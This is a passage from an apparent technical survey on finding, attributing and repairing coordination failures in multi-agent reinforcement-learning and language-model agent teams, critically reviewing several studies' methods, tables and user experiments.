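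In a simulated hospital, a clinician and an AI system treat a patient with sepsis, and the treatment fails. If the clinician had overridden the AI's recommendation at step 10, the treatment would have had an 82% chance of success. The clinician's and the AI's later reactions account for 45.6% of this effect, and the direct change in the patient's condition accounts for 54.4%.

Another test used two agents, trained by reinforcement learning, that carried objects across a grid on instructions from a language model. The researchers forced the second agent to pick up a green object instead of a pink one. The first agent did not react, and the language model gave a new instruction but could not act on the environment itself. The method therefore attributed the whole agent-related effect to the second agent and none to the other two. This is a sensible way to report who carried out a change, but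 it would hide the role of a planner whose bad instructions caused a failure.

Unlike the but-for test, the method distinguishes a repair that works through A's action alone from one that also needs B to react. If A's early braking prevents a collision only because B reacts to it, the repair depends on B's policy and may stop working once an engineer retrains B.

### What each agent could have known

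A degree of responsibility does not indicate whether an agent had reason to act differently. Chockler and Halpern use a separate measure, blame, that takes the agent's knowledge into account.

Both robots were fully responsible for the collision between A and B, but A took about seven times the risk. A knew it was meeting B, and going carried a 5% risk of a collision. B saw nobody, which happens in 82.6% of episodes. A is at the junction in 0.6% of episodes, so B's risk was 0.006 / 0.826, or about 0.7%.

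When two vehicles both sometimes fail to brake, *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly assigns more responsibility to the one that could have avoided the collision entirely. *CARGO* (2026), on cooperative driving, defines an agent's responsibility as the amount by which its action raises the risk of very bad outcomes above that of a safe reference policy. Reduced risk to one vehicle does not offset extra risk to another. The result depends on the reference policy, just as difference rewards depend on the default action.

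All of these measures would direct the engineer to A, even though the convention gives A priority. A contract in which B promises to give way would direct the engineer to B instead. The replays can't settle which robot is at fault, because that depends on what the robots ought to do.

### Finding the first unstable agent

Shefin and colleagues attribute failures without replaying alternatives. They use a two-stage method to look for "Patient-0", the first agent in an episode whose policy becomes unstable, and then trace how the instability spreads.

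**Stage 1: a test for each agent.** Let a* be the action that agent i's policy currently rates highest. The method defines the cost

Jᵢ(o) = −log πᵢ(a* | o),

which is low when the policy is confident in a*. It then shifts the observation slightly, by η, while keeping a* the same, and compares the new cost with a straight-line prediction:

Lᵢ = Jᵢ(o + η) − [Jᵢ(o) + ∇Jᵢ(o) · η].

The difference Lᵢ is the Taylor remainder. It is large where the cost curves sharply, so a small change in the observation could change the agent's behaviour. Shefin and colleagues record each agent's normal range of Lᵢ in episodes without faults. In a failing episode, they treat the first agent whose Lᵢ is clearly outside its normal range as the candidate for Patient-0.

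For example, suppose B waits with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−20(x − 0.3))), where x is the strength of its partner's signal. The table gives the remainder for η = 0.02.

| Signal x | B's preferred action | Taylor remainder |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | wait | 0.000003 |
| 0.32 | wait | 0.019 |
| 0 | go | 0.0002 |

The remainder is by far the largest at 0.32, where B is close to changing its mind.

The first alarm may come from an agent other than the faulty one, because the test examines how an agent responds to its observations, not the action it carries out. If a fault makes one agent move badly, that agent's observations may stay ordinary for a few steps, while a more sensitive teammate reacts at once. In one episode of Simple Spread with five agents, Shefin and colleagues disturbed agent 3 from step 5 to step 8, but the first alarm came from agent 1 at step 7.

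**Stage 2: tracing the influence back.** This stage uses a critic Qᵢ(s, **a**) for each agent i. The method treats −Qᵢ as a cost and calculates its first and second derivatives with respect to agent j's action, gᵢⱼ and Hᵢⱼ. The size of gᵢⱼ measures how strongly j affects i. The quantity

Dᵢⱼ = gᵢⱼᵀ Hᵢⱼ gᵢⱼ

shows whether that effect grows or levels off. With a one-dimensional action, a slope of 2 and a second derivative of 3, a deviation of 0.5 raises the cost by 2 × 0.5 + ½ × 3 × 0.5² = 1.375. With a second derivative of −3, it raises the cost by only 0.625. Shefin and colleagues call the first case accelerating, and there D is positive.

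Starting from the agent with the first alarm, the method gives each teammate j the score

I(j → i) = Σ ω × [Dᵢⱼ > 0] × |Lⱼ − average Lⱼ|,

where the sum runs over a short window before the alarm. The bracket is 1 when D is positive and 0 otherwise, and ω can give recent steps more weight. The method moves to the teammate with the highest score and repeats the calculation from there, until every remaining score is negligible or the path would return to an agent already on it. In the five-agent episode, this led from agent 1 back to agent 3.

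Only the sign of D enters the score, so a teammate with a weak accelerating influence can count as much as one with a strong influence. The strength appears in the final output, which Shefin and colleagues call a contagion graph. Each node shows how long an agent stayed unstable. Each arrow from one agent to another shows the average strength of the influence, how often it was both strong and accelerating, and the time between the two alarms.

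### How accurately the method finds the source

Shefin and colleagues tested the method on 500 episodes of Simple Spread with three agents, 500 with five agents, and 100 episodes of a StarCraft II battle between three marines and three enemies. They trained the teams with two algorithms, MADDPG and HATRPO, and caused each failure by forcing one agent to take its worst action. HATRPO does not learn the required kind of critic, so Stage 2 fits one to recorded episodes afterwards.

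| Task | Algorithm | First alarm correct | Downstream alarms corrected | Correct after Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Spread, 3 agents | MADDPG | 95.7% | 66.9% | 98.6% |
| Simple Spread, 3 agents | HATRPO | 99.1% | 66.7% | 99.4% |
| Simple Spread, 5 agents | MADDPG | 88.1% | 40.1% | 92.8% |
| Simple Spread, 5 agents | HATRPO | 98.9% | 48.6% | 99.2% |
| StarCraft II | MADDPG | 84.0% | 70.8% | 88.2% |
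| StarCraft II | HATRPO | 94.8% | 67.7% | 98.3% |

The final accuracy of 88.2–99.4% is far above the 20–33% expected from random guessing. Most of this accuracy comes from Stage 1, and the traceback adds at most 4.7 points. The study's text reports larger gains for MADDPG, of up to 8.2 points, and a correction rate of up to 76.9% in StarCraft II, but its table supports neither figure.

For MADDPG on StarCraft II, Stage 1 was wrong in 16% of episodes. If the traceback had corrected 70.8% of those errors, the final accuracy would have been about 95%, but it was 88.2%. Either many of the errors were not downstream alarms, or the traceback replaced some correct answers with wrong ones.

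Shefin and colleagues report no competing method for identifying Patient-0, saying that earlier detectors find unusual behaviour but don't identify its first source. But they could have used a simple baseline that flags the first agent to take an action with very low probability under its own policy. The injected faults replace an agent's chosen action with its worst one, so this check would probably find nearly all of them. It requires access to the policies, but so does their method.

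### Does the influence graph predict damage?

To test the influence measures, Shefin and colleagues attacked agent j and watched agent i. They attacked at critical moments, when j's influence on i was strong and accelerating, and at robust moments, when it was weak and not accelerating. They used the same attack strength at both and tested every ordered pair of agents, which produced 6,000 runs for three agents in Simple Spread, 20,000 for five, and 1,200 for StarCraft II.

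In Simple Spread, critical attacks caused longer instability than robust ones in 71.3–82.4% of comparisons. In StarCraft II, they did so in 54.5% of comparisons for MADDPG and 59.7% for HATRPO; chance would give 50%. With 600 pairs of runs, the standard error is about 2 points, so 54.5% is only weak evidence of an effect, especially because pairs from the same episode are not independent.

The researchers compared instability with two other measures, changes in reward and changes in the critic's estimates. Both showed the difference between critical and robust moments less often than instability did. The researchers claim an advantage of more than 20 points in most cases, but against the better alternative, it exceeded 20 points in two of the six settings and was 1.3 points in one.

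The choice of outcome is a more serious problem. "Instability" means an agent's Taylor remainder stays outside its normal range, so the study tests one part of the method against another. The reward comparisons described earlier were close to chance in most settings. The study therefore gives little reason to think removing a strong arrow from the graph would prevent a broken guarantee.

### Faults that nobody injected

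In the accuracy test, the experimenters chose which agent to attack, so every episode had a correct answer. Learned miscoordination has no such answer, because when A and B collide, both carry out exactly the actions their policies rank highest, and no agent deviates first.

The method assumes a single source per episode, so it would have to attribute the failure to one robot even though either could have prevented the collision. It might also flag neither robot, because the test detects uncertainty and can miss a policy that is confident but wrong. B is confident when it sees nobody, and in the example above its Taylor remainder is then 0.0002. This value is within B's normal range because B spends most of its time at junctions that look empty.

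Stage 2 also requires a critic that is differentiable with respect to each agent's action. "Go" and "wait" are separate choices, so the analyst has to treat them as the ends of a continuous scale, which can distort the derivatives. The critic may also be inaccurate for joint actions that were rare in training, which usually include those that lead to collisions.

The method is still promising for broken actuators and hijacked agents, which have a single source. For learned failures, researchers could use the influence graph to choose which actions to replay first, then use the replays to check whether those actions contributed to the failure. With thousands of possible changes, a good order would save considerable time. Shefin and colleagues have not tested the graph for this purpose.

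### Testing suspected causes in teams of language models

Developers of language-model agents already combine a guess about the cause of a failure with a replay of the task. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this for teams in which one agent, the orchestrator, plans the work and sends written instructions to the others. It divides the log of a failed task into separate attempts, asks a language model to name the faulty step in each, and edits the plan or instruction at that step. It then reruns the task from that step three times per edit.

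| Tasks | Edited attempts | Runs that succeeded | Suspected cause confirmed | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 72 | 17.6% | 15.3% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| GAIA, mixed difficulty | 99 | 17.6% | 16.2% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 34.9% | 23.8% | 28.6% |
| School mathematics | 198 | 49.0% | not reported | not reported | not reported |

The remaining suspected causes were partly confirmed, meaning that the edit brought the team closer to a solution. Many tests were inconclusive because the agents did not carry out the edited instruction. For example, one agent could not scroll to the bottom of a web page, so telling it to scroll there could not test the original diagnosis.

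Ma and colleagues also found that different edits could independently repair the same failure, so a failure may not have a single "correct" culprit. When they reviewed 29 failures that earlier researchers had labelled with one responsible agent and step, they considered 14 of the labels uncertain. Five of the uncertain cases involved poor coordination. In one, the orchestrator told a browsing agent to click a control that did not exist, and the browsing agent clicked an unrelated one instead of reporting the problem. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends identifying a set of plausible causes instead of one. The drawn card game, with its 19 remedies, supports the same approach for reinforcement learning.

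DoVer's success rates do not carry over to a typical policy network, because DoVer edits written instructions, which such a network does not have, and uses a language model to judge whether the agents followed the edit. Its reruns also make new random choices, so some may succeed by luck. Ma and colleagues compared DoVer with two self-correction methods, neither of which rescued any of 26 failed tasks, but rerunning the same steps without an edit would have been a better control.

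*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) handles randomness more directly by resampling one step from the same policy many times and measuring how the distribution of outcomes shifts. That would not work for robot B, which always goes when it sees nobody and so would go in every sample. The engineer has to force B to wait. With the noise held fixed, one such replay is enough to show that waiting would have prevented the collision.

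## Whether counterexamples help people and algorithms fix a team

After finding failing traces and deciding which behaviour caused them, an engineer still has to change the trained policies. An algorithm can train the policies further on the traces, or a person can study the traces and decide what to do. The most direct evidence on further training comes from Gangopadhyay and colleagues, who repaired the three teams (walkers, cars and ant) in which their Bayesian search had found failures.

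### Three kinds of failing trace

The repair depends on what the team could have done instead. Gangopadhyay and colleagues illustrate this with two agents that cross a small grid to a goal worth 10 points. One tile is on fire. The agents lose 1 point for moving and 2 for waiting.

- Some traces have a safe route to the goal. In one, agent 2 steps into the fire. It could move up instead, but agent 1 is entering that tile at the same moment and they would collide. The safe route is to wait for one step and then move up.
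- Some traces have only a safe stopping point. From certain starting tiles the agents cannot reach the goal without crossing the fire, so the best they can do is stop in front of it.
- Some traces are irrecoverable, because an agent is already in the fire when the episode starts.

The researchers assume that every trace has a safe route, without sorting the traces beforehand. They try to teach the team that route, and any traces that still fail go to a second stage. A trace that has a safe route can therefore reach the second stage because training missed the route.

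### How the repair works

In the first stage, a new policy called the sub-policy learns from scratch, using only the failing traces' starting conditions. When a step t leads to a state s′ that violates a requirement, its reward changes from Rₜ to

Rₜ + βₜ (φ(s′) − t),

where φ is the margin and βₜ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty covers every requirement, not just the one that the original trace violated, so agent 2 can't avoid the fire by running into agent 1.

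As written, φ is the sum of the local, mutual and global margins, which could turn a penalty into a bonus. If a walker's tilt has a margin of −0.2 and the distance between the walkers has a margin of 3, the sum is 2.8, and the team would gain 1.8β at step 1 for a violation. The program presumably adds only the negative margins, and anyone repeating the experiment should do the same.

The sub-policy then serves as a teacher for the original policy. For each action a that the sub-policy takes in a state s of a failing trace, training increases

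[π_old(a | s) / π_sub(a | s)] × A(s, a),

where π_old is the policy under repair. The advantage A measures how much better the action turns out than the sub-policy's critic expected. Increasing this product makes the original policy more likely to choose the corrective action, and a clipping rule keeps each change small. The update goes ahead only if the advantage is positive for all the actions in the trace.

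This caution is necessary because the agents share one network, so correcting one walker also changes the other, even in situations where it was doing well. An earlier version of the method, for single agents, gave every correction an advantage of 1. In a team, that would give trivial corrections as much weight as important ones, and each correction would disturb the teammates. Weighting corrections by advantage reduces the disturbance but can't rule it out, because the check covers only failing traces.

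The second stage continues to train the corrected policy on the traces that still fail. From the last state before the violation, reaching the goal no longer earns any reward. The policy instead earns a small reward δ for staying just on the safe side of the limit and a penalty for crossing it. The original critic would work against this training because, in the grid example, walking through the fire to the goal scores 7 points and standing still scores −10. A critic trained on safety alone gives standing still a value of 6δ. However, rewarding the team for staying close to the limit leaves it little room for error if something disturbs it.

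Gangopadhyay and colleagues prove that each update improves safety if the penalty outweighs the reward for the violating step, which means β > r / (t − φ). With a reward r of 2 at step t = 10 and a margin φ of −0.5, β must exceed about 0.19. The proof covers only average performance on the failing traces, so it doesn't show that every trace improves or that previously safe episodes stay safe.

### What the repair achieved

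| Team and requirement | Before | After stage 1 | After stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiWalker, local | 133 | 6 | 0 |
| MultiWalker, mutual | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| MultiWalker, global | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Cruise control, local | 25 | 0 | not needed |
| Cruise control, mutual | 50 | 5 | 0 |
| Cruise control, global | 21 | 0 | not needed |
| Ant, local | 115 | 10 | 0 |
| Ant, global | 70 | 22 | 10 |

The first stage removed about 90% of the 437 failing traces, and the second removed the rest except for ten irrecoverable ones from the ant. This is strong evidence that a team can learn to avoid the particular failures it practises on. Training took 45,000 steps for the walkers, 18,000 for the cars and 4 million for the ant.

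The comparison with other methods is less informative. One baseline trained a new team from scratch with a penalty for violations. It took the longest and corrected the fewest traces, which the researchers attribute to the penalty lacking the weight β. Retraining with a well-chosen penalty might have done better. The other baseline, the single-agent method, was about as fast as the new method but left more failures uncorrected. Unlike the new method, it penalised only one requirement, used an advantage of 1 and had no second stage. The experiment doesn't show which of these differences mattered.

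Making a team safer can also keep it from completing its task. In one repaired MultiWalker trace, the walkers stand still and balance the package instead of carrying it forward. This is the intended result when no safe route exists, but it leaves the package undelivered.

There seems to be no later study that applies this kind of repair to other learned teams.

### Why a clean retest is not a proof

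Gangopadhyay and colleagues retested the repaired MultiWalker team for 200 iterations and found no failures. This is encouraging, because a clumsy repair would probably have produced new failures that the search could find. But the search covers six uncertain starting quantities (each walker's angle and two velocities), and testing just three values of each in every combination would take 3⁶ = 729 episodes.

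The retest also covers only the three requirements in the table, so a team that never moved would pass if its walkers stayed upright and apart and kept the package off the ground.

*Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (2024) describes a loop that finds counterexamples, repairs the policy to remove them, and repeats until it finds no more. If a verifier does the search, any policy the loop returns is proven safe. The loop may never finish, though, because each repair can create new counterexamples.

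### A repair that leaves two robots waiting

Robots A, B and C show how a repair can create a new failure. Most of their collisions happen when B fails to see A and both go, so an engineer might teach A to yield whenever it sees B. Suppose that A fails to see B 5% of the time, independently of whether B sees A, and that neither robot starts or stops seeing the other during the meeting. A and B then collide only if neither sees the other, which has probability 0.12 × 0.05² = 0.0003.

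| When A and B meet | Original team | Repaired team |
|---|---|---|
| They collide | 0.60% of episodes | 0.03% |
| One goes and the other waits | 11.40% | 1.14% |
| Both wait | 0% | 10.83% |

The total collision rate for all three pairs falls from 1.0% to 0.43%, well below the 0.8% limit. But in more than a tenth of episodes, A and B see each other and both wait, so the team breaks the guarantee that every robot gets through within 50 steps.

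Training on counterexamples could easily produce this repair. Suppose the search treats glare on B's sensor as a starting condition. Every failing trace between A and B then begins with B unable to see A. When A waits in these episodes, B drives through safely, so the sub-policy earns a good return and the update passes its advantage check. The deadlocks occur only when B can see A, but the training set contains no such episodes, and A can't tell whether B sees it.

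A shared network could make matters worse. If every robot learned to yield to any partner it sees, collisions would fall to 0.05% of episodes, but both robots would wait in 0.20 × 0.95² = 18% of episodes.

This failure would show up in the average return much sooner than the collisions did. If each step of delay lowers the return by one point, a 50-step deadlock lowers it by 50, and the repair lowers the mean return by about 5.4 points. After a repair, an engineer should therefore check the return and retest every guarantee, including those the original team met.

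Two other repairs avoid the deadlock. The engineer could reverse the priority, so that A yields and B always goes, but A would then miss B in 5% of meetings and the collision rate would stay the same. Improving B's sensor so that it misses A only 2.5% of the time would halve their collisions and bring the total to 0.7%, which meets the limit without changing what any robot does when it sees another.

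### Training on probabilistic counterexamples

The repairs so far used individual traces. For guarantees that limit a probability, Ji and Filieri use critical subsystems as small training grounds for their single learning agent:

1. The agent explores its environment while a statistical test monitors how often it fails.
2. If the failure rate is probably above the limit, exploration pauses.
3. The algorithm updates its simplified model of the agent's experience and computes several minimal counterexamples from it.
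4. The agent practises in a simulation of each counterexample. It receives a penalty whenever it reaches an unsafe state, which lowers its estimate of the actions that led there.
5. Exploration resumes. No action is forbidden, but the agent now chooses the risky ones less often.

The table compares this method with ordinary Q-learning, or with a neural-network version of Q-learning in the last two environments. The safety rate is the share of exploration episodes without a failure.

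| Environment | Required safety rate | Ordinary learning | With counterexamples | Reward, ordinary | Reward, with counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete grid | 80% | 29.9% | 57.2% | 0.924 | 0.99 |
| Frozen lake | 65% | 33.9% | 44.3% | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Continuous grid | 80% | 54.8% | 68.7% | 0.753 | 0.78 |
| Mars rover | 80% | 68.1% | 77.5% | 0.947 | 0.86 |

Safety improved in every case, and reward fell only for the rover. None of these rates reaches the required level. However, Ji and Filieri report that the agent on the discrete grid passed its target during training and needed no more practice after the first 1,000 episodes.

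The failure rate fell by 39%, 16%, 31% and 29% in the four environments, a substantial average reduction of about 29%. The 40.3% average reduction in safety violations reported in the abstract of their study is actually the average relative increase in the safety rate.

Nobody appears to have tested this method on a team, and it is unclear how well it would work on one. Computing a counterexample took less than four seconds on average, but the simplified models had at most 149 states, and a team's model grows quickly with each added agent. Ji and Filieri also rely on Q-learning eventually converging for a single agent, but Gangopadhyay and colleagues note that multi-agent learning generally lacks such a guarantee.

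The penalty is also a problem. A and B collided because both went, so penalising both actions could teach both robots to wait, which leads back to the deadlock. B went because it saw nobody, so penalising that choice would also make it hesitate at junctions that really are empty.

The closest attempt with more than one agent is Zhao's. It uses apprenticeship learning, in which agents infer a reward function from an expert's demonstrations. The algorithm looks for a reward function whose best policies resemble the expert's behaviour and differ from the counterexamples found so far. Two agents had to cross an 8 × 8 grid, each with at most a 25% chance of entering an unsafe area. Using counterexamples lowered their chances from 92% and 87% to 34% and 26%, both still above the limit.

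These agents also did not interact, so the experiment could not produce or repair a coordination failure. Even without interaction, one round of training, checking and counterexample generation took about 1 hour 46 minutes on a 16 × 16 grid, and the algorithm allows up to 200 rounds.

### Answering a user's question about a plan

People may need something other than a raw trace. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2023), in *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries*, let a user ask why a team doesn't do its tasks in a particular order. In their example, three rescue robots fight a fire, remove an obstacle and save a victim. The user asks why robots I and II don't remove the obstacle first, leaving robot I to rescue the victim alone and robots II and III to fight the fire.

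To answer, the method builds an abstract model from recorded runs of the team. Each state lists the tasks that each agent has completed. The question becomes the formula

P>0 [◇(τ₁ ∧ ◇(τ₂ ∧ ◇τ₃))],

which means that, with some probability above zero, the robots complete task τ₁, later τ₂ and later still τ₃. The PRISM model checker then looks for a path that fits. If it finds none, the method runs the policies some more, starting from the states that match most of the user's plan, and checks again.

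If there is still no such path, the method explains why:

1. Find the first task in the plan that fails, here removing the obstacle.
2. Collect the states in which the team does complete that task, and compute the shortest logical condition that separates them from all other states.
3. Translate the condition into a sentence. In the example, the robots must fight the fire before they can remove the obstacle.
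4. Correct the plan accordingly and repeat until the whole plan is possible.

On the second pass, the method explains that robot I needs robot III's help with the victim. The user then has the reasons and a plan the team can follow. In tests with up to nine agents, the method took between 0.8 seconds and about two minutes to answer.

This is close to a search for counterexamples. If the user asked whether A and B can ever collide, a path in which they do would be a counterexample to □¬collision, the property that they never collide. But neither a yes nor a no is entirely reliable. A yes can be wrong because the abstract model leaves out the robots' positions, so it can join the start of one recorded run to the end of another and produce a path that no real run could follow. Boggess and colleagues argue that a yes must be right because every step of the path comes from a recorded run, but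 this doesn't guarantee that the steps can occur in sequence. Replaying the path would reveal the error, as with any spurious counterexample.

The reliability of a "no" answer depends on how much of the team's behaviour the recordings contain. The experiments used only ten additional runs per question. Even if all ten started with A and B meeting, there would be a 60% chance that none ended in a collision.

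### What the user study measured

Boggess and colleagues tested their explanations on 88 people recruited through university mailing lists. Participants saw the team's plan, an alternative plan that was impossible, and an explanation of why. They then decided whether a third plan was possible. Each person answered four questions with the new explanations and four with explanations from an adapted single-agent method. Half of the alternative plans contained one error and half contained several.

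With the new explanations, participants answered an average of 3.1 of the four questions correctly, compared with 0.6 with the baseline (t(87) = −17.0, Cohen's d = 1.8). They also rated the new explanations higher on all seven scales. The difference was statistically significant for understanding, satisfaction, detail and actionability, but not for completeness or for how well the explanations conveyed the robots' reliability and trustworthiness.

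Guessing whether a plan is possible should give about two correct answers out of four, so the baseline score of 0.6 suggests that the baseline explanations misled people. They named only the first error in a plan and sometimes left out that a task needed two robots, so a participant who corrected the named error would reasonably conclude that the new plan worked. The study shows that an incomplete explanation of a team's failure can be very harmful, but it does not show how much a complete one helps compared with a raw trace or no explanation.

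A single failing trace is also an incomplete explanation, so it could mislead an engineer in the same way.

A later paper, *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2025), drops the assumption that one joint policy has access to all information. When agents act separately and share no clock, it may be impossible to tell which of two tasks came first. The paper's diagrams show only the orderings that the agents' records establish, and its explanations distinguish tasks that "must" come first from those that "may" have to. In two user studies, participants again gave better answers and higher ratings. Like the 2023 study, these studies measured whether people understood the team, not whether people could repair it.

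### Evidence from people who debug

A few studies ask people to find faults, mostly in single agents. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) comes closest to testing counterexamples. It presents a tool that lets users describe a behaviour through drop-down menus, converts the description into temporal logic and plays matching clips from recorded episodes. For example, a user could ask for clips in which a car starts behind another and ends in a different lane, then narrow the search after watching them.

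Amitai and colleagues report that people were better at finding an agent's faults with the tool than with a fixed set of highlights, and that they formed and rejected their own hypotheses while searching. An earlier version of the paper, *ASQ-IT* (2023), describes a fault-finding study with 13 participants, eight with the tool and five with the highlights. The researchers made the faulty agent by combining two others. The result is promising evidence for searchable traces, but one or two unusually skilled participants could have changed it.

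*Interactive Explanations* (2021) let people change the policy of a Mario-playing agent. Participants fixed most of the bugs, and all but one fixed the bug that kept Mario from finishing the level. This shows that people can repair a policy through explanations, but the agent had no teammates whose behaviour the repair might change.

*Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer* (2024) comes closest to studying a developer faced with poor rewards. Fifteen experts spent 15 minutes debugging a training program whose faults lowered its average reward, and then continued with a diagnostic tool. Because everyone used the tool second, the additional faults they found could be due to the tool or the extra time. The faults were also coding errors, which can exist even when no guarantee is violated.

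Research on teams of language models has moved faster. *AgentStepper* (2026) compared a debugger with raw logs in a study of 12 people, and *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) observed eight people who corrected agents by editing their messages. *Autonomous Repair for Multi-Agent Systems via Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) collected 1,310 replayable failures and automatically searched for edits that would fix them. The method worked less well without its initial diagnosis step, so diagnosis seems to help repair in that setting. However, each of these repairs corrects the output of one failed task, while a repair to a trained policy has to hold in every later episode.

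No published study appears to have given one group of developers counterexamples and another group reward curves, then compared how many in each group repaired a learned team without breaking another guarantee. Such a study would settle the question for learned teams, but it would need far more people than the debugging studies above. If 40% of developers succeeded with reward curves and 70% with counterexamples, the study would need about 40 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The reward-curve group should also receive a log of unsafe events, because developers can easily collect one.

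None of these repair and user studies followed a team in everyday use. Researchers made the repairs in simulators, where they could restart any failing episode, and participants worked on prepared tasks in sessions as short as an hour. A warehouse operator would have to reproduce the failure from incomplete records, then decide whether to stop the robots while somebody retrained them.
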